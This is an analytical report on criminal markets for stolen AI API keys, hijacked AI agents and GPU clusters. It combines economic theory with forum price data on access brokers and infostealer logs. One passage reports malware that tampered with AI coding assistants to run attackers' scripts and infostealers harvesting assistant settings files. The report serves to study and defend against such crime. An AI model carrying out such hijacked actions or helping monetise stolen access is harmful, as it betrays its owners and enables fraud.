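# Criminal markets for hijacked AI agents, stolen AI keys and hijacked computing power

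## What is stolen, who trades it and what counts as a market

Criminals have long sold each other the means to commit cybercrime. Some break into company networks and sell the access. Others rent out thousands of infected home computers or sell passwords in bulk, leaving the fraud or extortion to their customers. Thieves now also target companies' paid accounts with AI providers, their assistants built on AI models, and the expensive processors that run those models. How much they steal is a separate question from whether they trade it among themselves, as they do with passwords and access to hacked networks.

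As of late 2026, there is good evidence from several sources that criminals resell stolen AI API keys, the secret strings that give software access to a paid AI model and identify the customer to bill. For example, Muncaster (2026) reports in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* that Google's investigators saw a "division of labor" between intruders and resellers. Investigators have also documented hijackings of AI agents (AI models connected to tools and accounts to carry out tasks for their owners) and GPU clusters (groups of linked processors that train or run AI models), but hardly any sales of either.

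### Keys, agents and processors

An API key works like a charge card number. Software sends it with each request, the provider runs the model to produce an answer (inference), and the key's owner is billed, usually by the amount of text the model reads and writes. A thief who copies the key can use the model for free. Attackers who stole a key from METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, used about $600,000 of its credits, The Hacker News reported in *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Consume AI Credits Worth About $600,000* (2026). Using someone else's paid access to AI models without permission is called LLMjacking. The cloud-security company Sysdig described the practice in May 2024.

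An ordinary user account can serve a thief almost as well as a key. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes the theft of session tokens, which keep a user logged in and let a thief in without the password. This report therefore treats keys and accounts as one good. Both can be passed on as a piece of text, so a dishonest seller can sell the same one to several buyers, and the provider or owner can cancel it at any time. The key lifetime, which is the time from a key's theft until it stops working, limits how much use a buyer can get from it.

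Some cheap AI access comes from fake accounts rather than stolen ones. Kirk, who works for the identity-security company Okta, separates account takeover from fake sign-ups, in which sellers register accounts in bulk to collect free trials and start-up credits. Either way, the seller typically runs a relay, a service that forwards customers' requests to an AI provider through access the relay controls. Google calls a relay that pools and resells unauthorised access a mixer. A good deal of demand also comes from people who are not criminals in any ordinary sense. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial AI access services, points to researchers and students who cannot afford the official price or who live where the provider does not sell, although providers' terms forbid any resale of keys. An error by the operators of one discount relay let Kirk find nearly 900 active users,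 but that relay ran on promotional cloud credits, so its user count is evidence of demand for cheap access and not much evidence about stolen keys.

A hijacked AI agent is valuable mainly for the access its owner has given it. If the agent is connected to a mailbox, code repository or payment system, whoever controls it can read what it reads and do what the owner allows it to do. The thief can also use the underlying model. Some infostealers (malware that copies passwords, login sessions and keys from an infected computer) now collect the settings files of AI coding assistants, which may contain API keys, according to Google research that Mitchell (2026) summarises in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*. Taking these files is only key theft, but Google also described malware that tampered with coding assistants so that they ran the attackers' scripts, which comes close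 to hijacking an agent.

The same research found that underground prices for AI accounts, including those for coding tools such as Cursor Pro and Devin, had more than doubled on average during 2026. The buyer of such an account may get only cheap use of the tool, unless the account still gives access to the victim's files and repositories. Sales of these accounts are therefore not necessarily a trade in agents.

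A thief who hijacks a GPU cluster gets raw processing power and can use it to run or train any model or to mine cryptocurrency. No AI provider sits in between to refuse a request, though a cloud company can still switch the machines off. In published cases, the thief often gets computing power without taking over an existing cluster. In one intrusion that Mitchell describes, the attacker created new machines inside a victim's cloud account and then applied for a larger allowance of graphics hardware. Criminal and state-backed groups have also installed their own models on companies' cloud servers and run them at the victims' expense, according to 龙玥's *黑客盯上AI“金矿”*, a Chinese news report on an interview with Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist. Neither report describes anyone reselling the hijacked computing power. Reselling it would be harder than selling keys in at least one respect,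 because the seller has to keep the intrusion going for as long as the customer is paying.

### The established trades

An access broker breaks into organisations and sells the access to others. The goods range from passwords for remote-login services to a working backdoor in a corporate network, according to *Steal, Deal and Repeat* (2025), the yearly assessment of internet crime by Europol, the European police agency. Brokers usually describe the victim in the listing and sometimes auction the access. Rapid7's *Initial Access Brokers have Shifted to High-Value Targets and Premium Pricing* (2026) covers five large forums in the second half of 2025 and reports rising asking prices. But Europol found that criminals sell access to large international companies and critical infrastructure privately, possibly for a share of the buyer's earnings, so public listings omit much of the high-value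 trade.

Botnet operators make money from the large sets of infected devices they control. Some run dropper services, which install a customer's malware on machines the operator has already infected; police took down several of the best-known ones in 2024. Others sell the use of home devices as residential proxies, which make a customer's traffic appear to come from an ordinary household. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026) notes that after a disruption a device is probably still vulnerable, so a different criminal may infect it again and put it back on the market. This is the older trade that most resembles a possible trade in GPU clusters, because the customer pays to use machines that belong to someone else.

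Ransomware groups lock or steal a victim's data and demand payment. Since about 2019, many have run ransomware-as-a-service, which *A Tale of Two Markets* (2022) defines as ransomware that its core developers license to affiliates. The affiliates carry out the attacks and share the ransom with the group. Licensing opened the business to people who could not have written the software. According to *Money Over Morals* (2023), a study of the Conti group, operators are typically salaried workers who recruit, write the malware and run the payment site, while affiliates work on commission and may buy access to a victim's network from an access broker.

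Accounts differ on whether the affiliate or the operator negotiates with the victim. *Money Over Morals* and *Showing the Receipts* (2024), a study of ransom payments, say the affiliate does. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes it as common for affiliates to break in, copy the data and leave negotiation and money laundering to the operator. Probably both happen, and the terms are open to bargaining. *Showing the Receipts* notes that affiliates may move freely between groups in search of a better commission, and Europol observed more than 120 active ransomware brands in 2025.

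Infostealer sellers deal in logs, each containing the data stolen from one infected computer. They have so many that they give some away. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* describes free batches that serve as teasers for weekly or monthly subscriptions. It examines one such batch, released on 2 August 2026, with logs from 5,871 machines in 162 countries. The batch contained thousands of unexpired session tokens for technology and AI providers, and dozens of valid API keys. Dozens is not many for that number of machines, though a seller has little reason to put the best logs in a free sample. More importantly, AI keys can reach criminal buyers through a supply line that already existed.

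### Four signs of a market

Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, reports that the intruders in Google's cases sometimes used the stolen access for their own operations and sometimes sold it to other attackers. The victim's bill looks much the same in both cases, so large losses from stolen keys do not establish that a market exists.

Europol uses the word commodity for any digital asset, resource or service that criminals can "readily" buy, sell or trade. Four signs help to show whether something is readily traded: repeated sales between strangers, specialised roles, comparable prices, and ways to enforce deals.

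Repeated sales between strangers matter because selling a stolen password to a friend does not show that other thieves could find buyers. Strangers need another basis for trust. *Inside Crypter-as-a-Service* (2026) examines how a restricted, mainly Russian-speaking forum provides this for people who sell crypters, which are tools that hide malware from antivirus software. The forum's rules create trust, so crypter developers can sell to malware operators they do not know. The paper argues that without such rules, the market would stay fragmented and exposed to exit scams, in which a seller or a site's administrators disappear with other people's money.

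Specialised roles are one sign of a market, because they appear when people can live off one step of a crime and buy in the others. But a single gang can also divide its work internally, as Conti did with its salaried staff, and sell nothing to outsiders. Specialisation can also be hard to see in advertisements. *Entanglement* (2022) cites two long studies of underground advertising, one of eight anonymous markets over six years and one of a well-known forum over eleven. Both found few listings for specialised services, despite clear evidence from elsewhere that cybercriminals specialise. The six-year study suggests that critical steps may be difficult to outsource. *Entanglement* argues instead that much of the work takes ordinary IT skill and no secrecy, so criminals can hire for it outside the underground. A shortage of advertisements is therefore weak evidence that a trade does not exist.

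Prices can be compared when several sellers offer similar goods and buyers can tell a good deal from a bad one. Almost all published figures are the asking prices in sellers' advertisements, which may differ from what buyers pay. Prices for access to a company are hard to compare because they vary with the victim's sector, revenue and country and with the level of access. Prices for AI access are easier to compare because the provider publishes an official price and sellers can quote a discount from it. Kirk saw discounts of 70% to 90% off standard subscriptions, and 龙玥 reports discounts of up to 97%.

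Criminal markets need their own ways to enforce deals because a cheated buyer cannot go to court. One is escrow, in which a third party holds the payment until the buyer has checked the goods. Another is to offer refunds or replacements. According to 龙玥, some sellers of AI accounts promise free new credentials if the provider bans the first set. Reputation probably helps the most. Europol describes how criminals build it through years of presence, completed deals and good reviews, and how some forums may require newcomers to pay a deposit before seeing any listings. None of this works especially well. Europol found in 2026 that exit scams remained endemic on criminal marketplaces, and praise can be easy to get. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes two newly arrived sellers of AI access who quickly collected endorsements from other users. Those endorsements may be honest, but it is hard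 for outsiders to tell whether they came from satisfied customers or the seller's friends.

A thief copies a company password from an accountant's infected laptop, logs in, changes the bank details on an invoice and collects the money. This is a serious crime, but it involves no market. In a second version, the thief instead advertises the password on a forum, giving the company's country and revenue and a price close to that of similar listings. A ransomware affiliate who has never met the thief buys it, and the forum's moderator holds the payment until the affiliate has logged in. The thief goes back to stealing passwords and sells another one to somebody else the following week. This version has all four signs of a market. The company's own records might look much the same in both versions, with an unfamiliar login using a valid password.

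Of the four, only repeated sale between strangers is essential to a market. The other three make the selling more likely to last.

### What each kind of evidence can show

The company in that example could not tell from its own records whether a sale had taken place, and most sources on criminal trade have similar gaps. Advertisements show that somebody offered a good at a price, but not that the seller had it or that anyone bought it. Europol warns that many data brokers overstate their goods or advertise fakes. Leaked records, such as a gang's internal chats, show what criminals did when they thought nobody was watching, but only for one group over one period. Decoys, which are fake systems that researchers deliberately leave exposed, show attacks. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports that decoys in one campaign recorded 35,000 attack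 sessions against AI systems between December 2025 and January 2026. That campaign is evidence of a market only because the researchers also traced the access to a reseller. Incident investigators establish the damage and the intruder's steps, but often lose track of the stolen access once it leaves the victim's systems. Test purchases provide the most direct evidence of trade, since the researcher pays and sees what arrives, but the goods may not reveal where the seller got them.

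## What economic theory predicts about selling stolen access

Economic theory suggests which goods thieves would sell, to whom and in what form. These predictions can be checked against evidence from real markets, but theory alone cannot establish that anyone sells stolen access.

### Why a thief would sell

*Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (Herley and Florêncio, 2009) notes that criminals were advertising stolen card numbers for between $0.50 and $12, even when the accounts behind them held thousands of dollars. A thief who could get $2,000 from a card would use it rather than sell it for 50 cents. The paper concludes that the goods on open criminal markets are mostly easy to steal and hard to turn into money.

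Some thieves sell because another criminal can do more with the access. Someone who collects passwords in bulk may know nothing about ransomware, so the login to a hospital's network is worth little to that person and perhaps a great deal to a ransomware affiliate. Selling can also be less risky. The buyer takes on the fraud or extortion, which leaves a trail of payments and messages, and the seller takes a smaller but surer sum. (It is not free of risk, since the buyer may be a police officer.)

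A thief may also sell access because they have more than one person can use. This reason is especially strong for AI API keys. Few individuals have a personal use for $600,000 of inference, the amount METR lost through one stolen key, but a few hundred paying customers could use it up quickly. The reason hardly applies to a company's network, where a second intruder mostly interferes with the first.

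### The market for lemons

A sale may not happen even when it would benefit both sides. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) explains why, using the example of used cars. The owner knows whether a car is a "lemon", American slang for a bad car, but the buyer does not. Good and bad cars therefore sell at the same price, which reflects the average quality. That price is less than a good car is worth, so some owners of good cars keep them. The average quality then falls, and buyers offer even less.

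In Akerlof's numerical example, this process destroys the whole market. Car quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car of quality x at x dollars and a buyer values it at 1.5x, so every car ought to change hands. But at a price of $1, only owners of cars with quality below 1 will sell. The average quality on offer is then 0.5, which is worth 75 cents to a buyer. At any other price, the cars on offer are also worth less to buyers, on average, than the price, so nobody trades.

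Herley and Florêncio argued that the chat channels where criminals traded in the 2000s were worse markets than used-car lots. Cheats, known as rippers, took payment and delivered nothing. A seller could not prove what a stolen bank login was worth, because anyone can alter a screenshot of a balance. Sellers could also sell the same login to several people. A ripper with a bad reputation could switch to a new name. According to a study they cite, 22% of the card numbers posted in one channel failed a simple arithmetic check, so they could not have been real.

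Herley and Florêncio described the risk of meeting a ripper as a tax on every deal and illustrated its size with an example. Suppose a working card yields $35 in fraud after the banks have blocked most attempts, and cards sell for $3.50. A buyer who wants to double the money needs $7 back for each card bought, so the price makes sense if one card in five works. The other 80% come from rippers. That figure is only illustrative and depends heavily on the assumed yield. If a working card yielded $17.50, the rippers' share would be 60%. They could not measure the true share because none of the studies they reviewed had confirmed any sales.

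The tax gives criminals a reason to keep dealing with partners who have delivered before. Herley and Florêncio therefore expected the market to split into two tiers. Organised groups would trade privately and make most of the profit, while beginners and rippers would fill the open channels. If this is right, a channel full of advertisements may contain very little trade.

### How criminals reduce cheating

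Criminals have since found ways to discourage cheating. *The Cybercrime Industry* (Lusthaus, 2025) draws on interviews with almost 250 police officers, security professionals and former cybercriminals in 20 countries. One veteran told Lusthaus that the old chat channels kept no record of conversations, so traders could not judge whom to trust. Forums began to replace these channels around 2000. A forum keeps old posts, so a seller can build a reputation over years and lose it through one fraud.

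Closed forums commonly require two existing members to vouch for a newcomer, and may make those sponsors compensate anyone the newcomer cheats. Administrators or hired arbitrators settle disputes by examining chat logs. Escrow agents typically take a commission of 3% to 5%. These arrangements work when a seller expects to earn more from future deals than from taking the current buyer's money and not delivering.

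The leaked archive of Darkode, a closed English-language forum that police shut in 2015, gives an idea of how well such rules work. Lusthaus and a colleague found 160 disputes they could classify. In 21.9%, the seller had taken the money and delivered nothing, and in another 14.4% the goods were defective or incomplete. The median loss was $300. Administrators banned the accused in 12.5% of cases and secured compensation in 9.4%, while more than three-quarters had none of the standard outcomes. Darkode also had no formal escrow system. Nobody knows how many deals went smoothly, so these figures don't show how often deals failed. Lusthaus gives more weight to the fact that criminals mostly worked alone in the 1990s and trade took off once forums existed. This suggests that forums helped trade grow, although far more money was also moving online by then.

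Other studies support this. In *You Can Tell a Cybercriminal by the Company they Keep*, Campobasso, Rădulescu and colleagues (2023) searched 23 forums for 836 aliases of indicted cybercriminals. They were more likely to find evidence of serious trade where administrators verified sellers and did not trade themselves, though their method depends on whom the police chose to pursue. In *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation*, Allodi (2017) spent about six months getting into a Russian forum and found that most sellers there used escrow and that administrators systematically punished rippers. In *Go See a Specialist?*, van Wegberg, Miedema and colleagues (2020) found that a seller's profile predicted sales on anonymous markets better than the product's features did, as one would expect if buyers worry mainly about being cheated.

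I think the two sides are less far apart than they look.

Herley and Florêncio described markets with almost no rules, and Lusthaus described what criminals built to fix that. A new trade, such as the one in AI access, could resemble either kind of market.

### The economics of a key that expires

Keys raise a further problem, because they stop working. All the figures for keys below are illustrations, chosen for easy arithmetic.

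Suppose a relay's customers use c dollars of inference an hour through one stolen key, measured at the provider's list price. The key lasts L hours on average, and the relay sells at a discount d. The expected revenue from the key is:

(1 − d) × c × L

If stolen access runs up charges of $200 an hour (c), lasts ten hours (L) and sells at a 60% discount (d), customers pay $80 an hour, or $800 in all, while the victim's bill grows by $2,000. The formula leaves out the cost of running the relay. It also does not account for any effect of usage on how long access lasts, although heavy use probably makes the owner notice sooner.

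A relay operator would pay up to $800 for a key that certainly worked. If buyers think that only 30% of the keys on offer work, they will pay at most 30% of that, or $240. A thief with a working key who could get $400 from a regular partner will stay out of this market. Sellers of dead keys have no better option, so they remain. Once only 10% of the keys work, buyers will pay at most $80, and a thief who would have accepted $200 leaves too.

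More generally, if a share w of keys work and a working key is worth V to the buyer, a thief who can get R elsewhere will sell only if w × V is at least R. In the example, the thief with the $400 alternative would sell only if at least half the keys worked. Some trade can continue even if fewer work, because a thief with no other use for a key will accept almost any price.

Unlike the buyer of a used car, the buyer of a stolen key can find out immediately whether it works. But a seller who lets the buyer test the key before paying has given it away, because the buyer can copy it. A successful test also doesn't show how long the key will last or how many other people have bought it.

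Selling use of the key through a relay avoids much of this. Customers never hold the key, can buy a little at a time and can leave when the service fails. The relay's operator can still cheat them, for instance by substituting a cheaper model. Researchers have made test purchases to check for this.

A relay also benefits from pooling keys. If thieves supply r keys an hour and each lasts L hours on average, about r × L keys are live at any time. When providers revoke keys faster, the relay needs more stolen keys to keep the same number live, and it earns less from each. If keys last ten hours, keeping 50 live takes 5 thefts an hour, and each key earns $800. If they last one hour, it takes 50 thefts an hour, and each key earns $80.

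A relay's pool of keys is worth more to the customer than the same keys would be separately. Someone who buys a single key loses all access when it stops working, whereas a relay with 50 keys loses only 2% of its capacity when one fails. This advantage depends on keys failing independently, so pooling doesn't protect the customer if a provider cancels most of the pool at once.

Economic theory predicts that criminals will sell short-lived access as a subscription or prepaid service, with the seller replacing whatever stops working, and durable access as single items. Suppose that finding a seller, checking the goods and arranging payment takes an hour. That is too much effort for a key that lasts an hour, but it hardly matters for three months of access to a company. Buyers of durable access may also want to be the only intruder, which a one-off exclusive sale suits better.

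Older trades roughly fit this prediction. Okta found that infostealer sellers offer weekly and monthly subscriptions to fresh logs. On the Russian forum Allodi studied, sellers rented out exploit kits, which are web servers that attack visitors' computers, for a week to a month at a time, but sold standalone exploits outright. The forum is weaker evidence, because Allodi also found that exploits went out of date more slowly than people often assumed. Sellers may have rented out the kits because somebody had to run the servers.

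### What sold on anonymous markets

The best large test of which criminal goods become standard products is *Plug and Prey?* (van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues, 2018), the six-year study of underground advertising that *Entanglement* cites. It starts from every business's choice between making something and buying it. In theory, interchangeable goods suit an open market of strangers, while goods tailored to one buyer require a closer relationship or in-house work. If cybercrime had become a matter of buying standard parts, those parts should have appeared on anonymous online markets, which offered escrow and customer reviews.

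The researchers collected 44,000 listings and more than 564,000 transactions from eight such markets between 2011 and 2017, from the original Silk Road to AlphaBay. They used customer feedback as a stand-in for sales, so their revenue figures are conservative. Software trained on 1,500 hand-labelled listings sorted the goods into categories. The table shows results for some goods that criminals sell to other criminals.

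| Category | Listings | Estimated revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Cash-out (mainly stolen card details) | 12,125 | $7,864,318 |
| Websites, including proxies and hacked servers | 664 | $286,405 |
| E-mail lists and spam services | 550 | $97,280 |
| Malware | 310 | $57,598 |
| Botnets | 125 | $46,904 |
| Exploits | 115 | $17,603 |
| Hosting | 20 | $1,182 |

Cash-out goods brought in about 93% of the revenue from sales between criminals. The researchers found no listings for three of the components they looked for, including customer support for fraud schemes and code that alters a bank's web page on a victim's computer. They concluded that the shift to standard goods was "spottier" than people had assumed. Sales between criminals came to around $2 million in 2016, while the FBI put that year's ransomware profits at over $1 billion, so ransomware groups were evidently getting most of what they needed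 elsewhere.

They may have been getting it from forums, private partners or their own staff, none of which the study covered. The researchers also say that subscriptions and affiliate schemes are poorly suited to anonymous markets, so their data cannot show whether short-lived goods sell better as subscriptions.

The study bears on the lemons argument because strangers completed a great many deals on markets with escrow and reviews, and the best-selling goods were ones that don't last. A stolen card number loses its value soon after the first buyer's spending alerts the card company, much as a stolen key does when its owner sees the bill. Consumers also bought stolen Netflix and Spotify accounts in batches of two to ten, which the researchers attribute to the accounts' short lives. A batch is a small pool that the customer manages, so a subscription is not the only way to sell goods that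 expire. Batches probably work best when the accounts are very cheap.

### Predictions for the three goods

Stolen keys should trade readily because keys to the same provider are close substitutes, many customers can share one, and everyone can judge prices against the official one. Most final customers should buy discounted use from relays, which steal keys themselves or buy them in bulk from thieves. Raw keys should be cheap, and sellers should offer them in batches or promise replacements. Large relays should have an advantage because they can absorb the loss of a key more easily. If most customers instead buy single keys at close to their full resale value, then either keys last longer than this reasoning assumes or buyers have found a good way to tell honest sellers from scammers.

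Hijacked AI agents should be much harder to sell as standard goods. An agent that can approve a company's payments has little in common with one that reads somebody's calendar. A seller who describes the access in enough detail to justify a price may also help the victim recognise it. The thief can instead sell the parts that already have a market, such as keys and passwords. Theory therefore predicts few public listings, widely varying prices and private sales to known partners, which is how access brokers sell their most valuable goods. That could change if very many people ran the same agent with the same kinds of accounts attached, because thieves could then sell access in batches.

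**GPU clusters.** Processing power is a standard good that customers can measure quickly, so the lemons problem is milder at the start of a rental. Keeping the service running is harder, because clusters are much scarcer than keys and a seller who loses one is unlikely to have another ready. A thief can also mine cryptocurrency, which requires no customers, and competition from legal rental companies limits the price of an unreliable stolen machine. Theory therefore predicts that thieves will mostly use hijacked clusters themselves. It predicts that those who do sell will charge by the hour, or run an AI model on the cluster and sell cheap answers from it. Customers buying answers might never learn that a stolen cluster was involved.

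## What access brokers charge: evidence from forum listings

An access broker has to tell buyers enough to justify the price without alerting the victim. Cyberint's *Initial Access Brokers Report* (2025) includes a typical advertisement from a Russian-language forum, in which a familiar seller asked $1,200 for access to an American corporation. The seller listed the company's industry and revenue, the number of computers on its network, the remote-access software the buyer would use, and the stolen account's rights, which were those of an ordinary user. Some sellers also name the victim's antivirus product. The threat-intelligence firm KELA found that 99% of public listings left out the victim's name, according to Dark Reading's *Average Cost to Buy Access to a Compromised Company*.

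### What affects the price

The largest measured price difference comes from the stolen account's rights. *All Access Pass* (Kivilevich, 2021) analysed more than 1,000 listings that KELA collected between July 2020 and June 2021. Access with domain administrator rights, which give control of every computer in a company's Windows network, cost on average at least ten times as much as access with user rights. An affiliate who buys administrator access can skip much of the work between breaking in and locking the victim's files.

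Kivilevich also found that the price depended mainly on the victim's revenue and size. Access to a small firm cost $100 to $200, while one seller wanted 12 bitcoin, then about $460,000, for access to an Australian company with revenue of $500 million. Brokers usually copy the revenue figure from a business directory, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Exploit Low-Cost Initial Access Broker Market* reports that they use it to justify their prices. But price and claimed revenue are only loosely related. On Exploit, a long-running Russian-language forum, Rapid7 found that the average claimed revenue fell from about $314 million in late 2024 to $58 million in late 2025, while the average price rose sixfold. On BreachForums, claimed revenue rose slightly while the average price halved.

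Reports disagree on whether a victim's country affects the price. CrowdStrike's *Access Brokers*, which covers advertisements posted since 2019, reports higher average asking prices for organisations in the United States, Britain and Canada. Abnormal AI's *The Price of Secrets* (2024) also lists country among the main factors. But Flare's *Initial Access Brokers, Russian Hacking Forums, and the Underground Corporate Access Economy* (2023), an analysis of 72 auctions on Exploit, found almost no difference between American companies and others after excluding unusually high prices. These findings may be compatible if, as Kivilevich suggests, the United States has more profitable companies. Much of the apparent effect of country on price would then be due to revenue.

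Flare found larger differences between sectors. Access to manufacturers averaged just over $2,000 and access to retailers just under $750. The 72 auctions covered 18 sectors, so some of these averages may be based on as few as four listings. CrowdStrike's average was $6,151 for government bodies and $3,827 for academic institutions.

Prices also depend on the seller. CrowdStrike found that established brokers asked for more, and that two brokers advertising the same access sometimes asked different prices. In Flare's sample, sellers' average prices ranged from $558 to $1,400.

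### Auctions, exclusive sales and escrow

Many brokers on Exploit sell by auction. The seller sets an opening bid, a minimum increase and a "blitz" price, at which a buyer can end the auction immediately. If the opening bid is $1,000, the minimum increase $200 and the blitz price $2,000, the second bidder must offer at least $1,200, but anyone can buy the access outright for $2,000. Flare averaged blitz prices, so its figures are higher than the average opening bid for the same listings, and probably higher than many winning bids.

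Some brokers want a single buyer for their whole stock. Kivilevich describes one who offered 70 company logins as a single lot, and another who promised one customer a constant supply of administrator access. Such brokers occasionally ask for a percentage of the ransom instead of a fixed price. This reduces the lemons problem described earlier, because a broker who supplies useless access earns nothing, but the broker then has to trust the buyer to report the ransom honestly.

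Escrow suits a fixed-price sale better, because the buyer can check the access just by logging in. Secmons' *Initial Access Brokers in the Cybercrime Economy* describes escrow as a feature of the marketplaces where brokers sell. However, the main price studies count advertisements, so they cannot show how many buyers use it.

### Why one average rose fortyfold while another fell

Rapid7 (2025) examined hundreds of posts from the second half of 2024 and found an average price of just over $2,700, with nearly 40% of offers between $500 and $1,000. For the second half of 2025, Rapid7 reported an average of $113,275. Yet *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (Chainalysis, 2026) includes figures from the cybercrime-prevention firm Darkweb IQ in which the average price of access to a victim fell by about 69% between early 2023 and early 2026.

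| Source | Period | Forums | Sample | Average price | Median or spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kivilevich | July 2020–June 2021 | Various | Over 1,000 listings | $5,400 | Median $1,000 |
| Flare | May–July 2023 | Exploit | 72 auctions | $4,699 | $1,328 average without outliers |
| Cyberint | 2023 | Exploit, XSS, BreachForums, RAMP | Not given by year | $1,979 | Median $1,000 |
| Cyberint | 2024 | Same four | Not given by year | $2,047 | 58% under $1,000 |
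| Rapid7 | July–December 2024 | Exploit, XSS, BreachForums | Hundreds of posts | $2,726 | Nearly 40% at $500–1,000 |
| Rapid7 | July–December 2025 | Same three, plus DarkForums and RAMP | 530 threads | $113,275 | Not given |
| Darkweb IQ, via Chainalysis | Early 2023 to early 2026 | Not given | Not given | $1,427, falling to $439 | Not given |

Most of the increase Rapid7 reports probably comes from the forums it added. DarkForums and RAMP supplied 429 of the 530 threads in late 2025. RAMP's average price was almost $6,400. Rapid7 says only that DarkForums' average was the highest by a very large margin, but the other figures allow a rough estimate.

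If all 530 threads listed a price, the asking prices totaled about $60 million. RAMP accounts for $1.3 million of that. The three older forums had 101 threads, which would add about $5 million even at an average of $50,000 each. That would leave more than $53 million for the 221 threads on DarkForums, or over $240,000 per thread.

This is very unlikely to be a normal price on DarkForums, which Rapid7 describes as having relatively open registration and low- to mid-tier access offers. A few enormous asking prices more likely explain the figure. For example, ten listings at $5 million each would add about $94,000 to the average for all 530. Buyers probably paid few such sums, since Chainalysis could trace only about $14 million in payments to access brokers in all of 2025.

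A few huge listings affect the median much less than the average, because the median is the middle price. Such listings pushed Kivilevich's average to more than five times the median. Cyberint's median for 2023 was also $1,000. In 2024 Cyberint's average rose slightly, but the share of listings under $1,000 went from 41% to 58%, so the median must have fallen below $1,000. Rapid7 gives no median, so its figures can't show whether the typical listing became more expensive in late 2025. The sixfold rise on Exploit suggests that some sellers raised their prices, though the figure is based on 53 threads.

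Darkweb IQ attributes the fall in its average price to automation and infostealer logs, which it says have created an "oversupply" of cheap access that is often hard to use, but says tested access with high privileges still sells at a premium. Nadeau (2024) reports that the average price of stolen cloud logins in IBM's data also fell steadily from 2022 to 2024. Prices at the bottom of the market have therefore probably fallen. The size of the drop is uncertain, because adding many cheap logins lowers the average even if the price of each kind of access stays the same.

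Rapid7 announced that 71% of the deals in its 2024 sample offered privileged access, but it counted any stated level of rights as privileged, including those of an ordinary domain user. Infosecurity Magazine reports that domain user accounts appeared in 19.9% of sales and domain administrator accounts in only 5.5%.

### The mass market for infostealer data

Infostealer logs sell for far less than access to a company. In *Malware Finances and Operations* (2023), Nurmi, Niemelä and Brumley followed this trade from infection to resale. Starting from a hacking forum, their software joined Telegram and Discord channels and downloaded 245 batches of logs that criminals had shared in 2019 and 2020, covering 1.8 million infections. They also copied listings for about 480,000 infected devices from Genesis Market between April 2019 and May 2022. Genesis sold passwords and login sessions along with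 software that let the buyer imitate the victim's browser.

The median asking price for access to a device on Genesis was $5, and 91% of prices were between $1 and $20. On average, the price was $6.26 plus five cents for each service whose logins the malware had stolen. The victim's country did not affect the price.

For single accounts, the researchers looked at Database Market, where sellers offered logins for PayPal, Spotify and other services. They collected 33,896 pages between November 2021 and June 2022. Sellers wrote their advertisements in many formats, so the researchers checked a random sample of 599 by hand. The median price was $7, and 91% of prices were between $1 and $30.

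To test whether the infections in the shared logs supplied Genesis, the team looked for victims who used unusual combinations of websites. They identified 2,116 such victims on Genesis and found 106 of them (5%) in the logs. The logs covered only a small part of all infections and the matching rule was strict, so the result shows that infostealer victims ended up for sale on Genesis but not what share of its stock they made up.

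Nurmi and colleagues used these prices to describe a value chain:

- A developer rents out an infostealer for $125 to $200 a month.
- The customer infects victims, sometimes paying $100 to $500 to have a million e-mails sent and another $25 to $50 for a million addresses.
- A wholesale market such as Genesis sells access to each infected device for $1 to $20.
- A retailer can take the accounts from that device and sell them separately for $1 to $30 each.
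- The final buyer uses an account for fraud or some other purpose.

An average device on Genesis came with logins for 48 services, so a retailer who paid $5 for it spent about 10 cents per service. Reselling every login at the median price of $7 would bring a large profit, but many of the logins were probably worthless, and the median covers only accounts that somebody thought worth advertising.

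Nurmi and colleagues concluded that wholesale was "the single weakest link in the chain" and advised police to concentrate on it, because access to so many devices passed through one marketplace, Genesis. (The FBI seized Genesis's web address in April 2023.) This advice depends on criminals having no good substitute for Genesis, but Flare's analysts thought that brokers were also finding company logins in other log shops and on Telegram. Nurmi and colleagues were less hopeful about protecting individual users, because infostealers had infected computers despite antivirus software and a copied login session can get around an extra security code. They called for research into new guidelines for businesses that address these weaknesses.

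Genesis's listings show asking prices, but *Know Your Cybercriminal* (Campobasso and Allodi, 2023) measured sales. It monitored an invitation-only Russian market for stolen browser profiles over 161 days in 2021. The market removed each profile from its listings once it sold, so the researchers recorded a sample of new profiles every night and later checked which had disappeared, allowing for those that buyers had only reserved. They filled gaps in the data with a statistical model.

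An estimated 10% to 15% of profiles sold within a day. The chance of a sale then dropped sharply and was negligible after six days, as expected for goods that expire. Profiles on offer cost $21.32 on average, while those that sold cost $25.96. An average of asking prices can therefore be too low as well as too high, because it includes cheap goods that nobody wants. North American profiles made up 12% of the supply but about 35% of sales. The number and type of stolen accounts had little influence on what people bought, although the number of services largely determined the asking price on Genesis. The two studies examined different markets with different methods, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that sellers' prices may not reflect buyers' preferences.

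The market's estimated revenue over the whole period was $540,000 to $715,000, which is modest for a leading market that advertised nearly 100,000 people's data.

Buyers pay $1,000 for access to a company, rather than $5 for a device, partly because a broker has already done the sorting. Flare considers it highly likely that many access brokers search infostealer logs for company logins, then use them to establish access that they can resell. That search is becoming easier. *Criminal marketplace sells infostealer logs with AI-written profiles of their owners* (Markovic, 2026) describes a market where buyers can search victims by job, employer and access. If such services spread, brokers who only find and resell passwords may earn less, but administrator rights would still be scarce.

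### What listings cannot show

Brokers had allegedly sold 25% of the access listed in KELA's sample. A few of these sales closely match later attacks. One broker advertised access to Gyrodata, an American technology supplier to energy companies, on 16 January 2021 and sold it two days later. The DarkSide ransomware group named Gyrodata as a victim on 20 February, and the company's investigation found that the intrusion began around 16 January. Kivilevich concluded that the buyer was probably a ransomware affiliate. The case shows that a forum listing can lead to an attack, but not how often this happens.

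CrowdStrike's *Increasing Relevance of Access Broker Market Shown in Improved ECX Model* reports that advertised prices often change during private negotiations. It also reports several confirmed payments of up to $100,000 for access to one organisation, so very high advertised prices are not always unrealistic.

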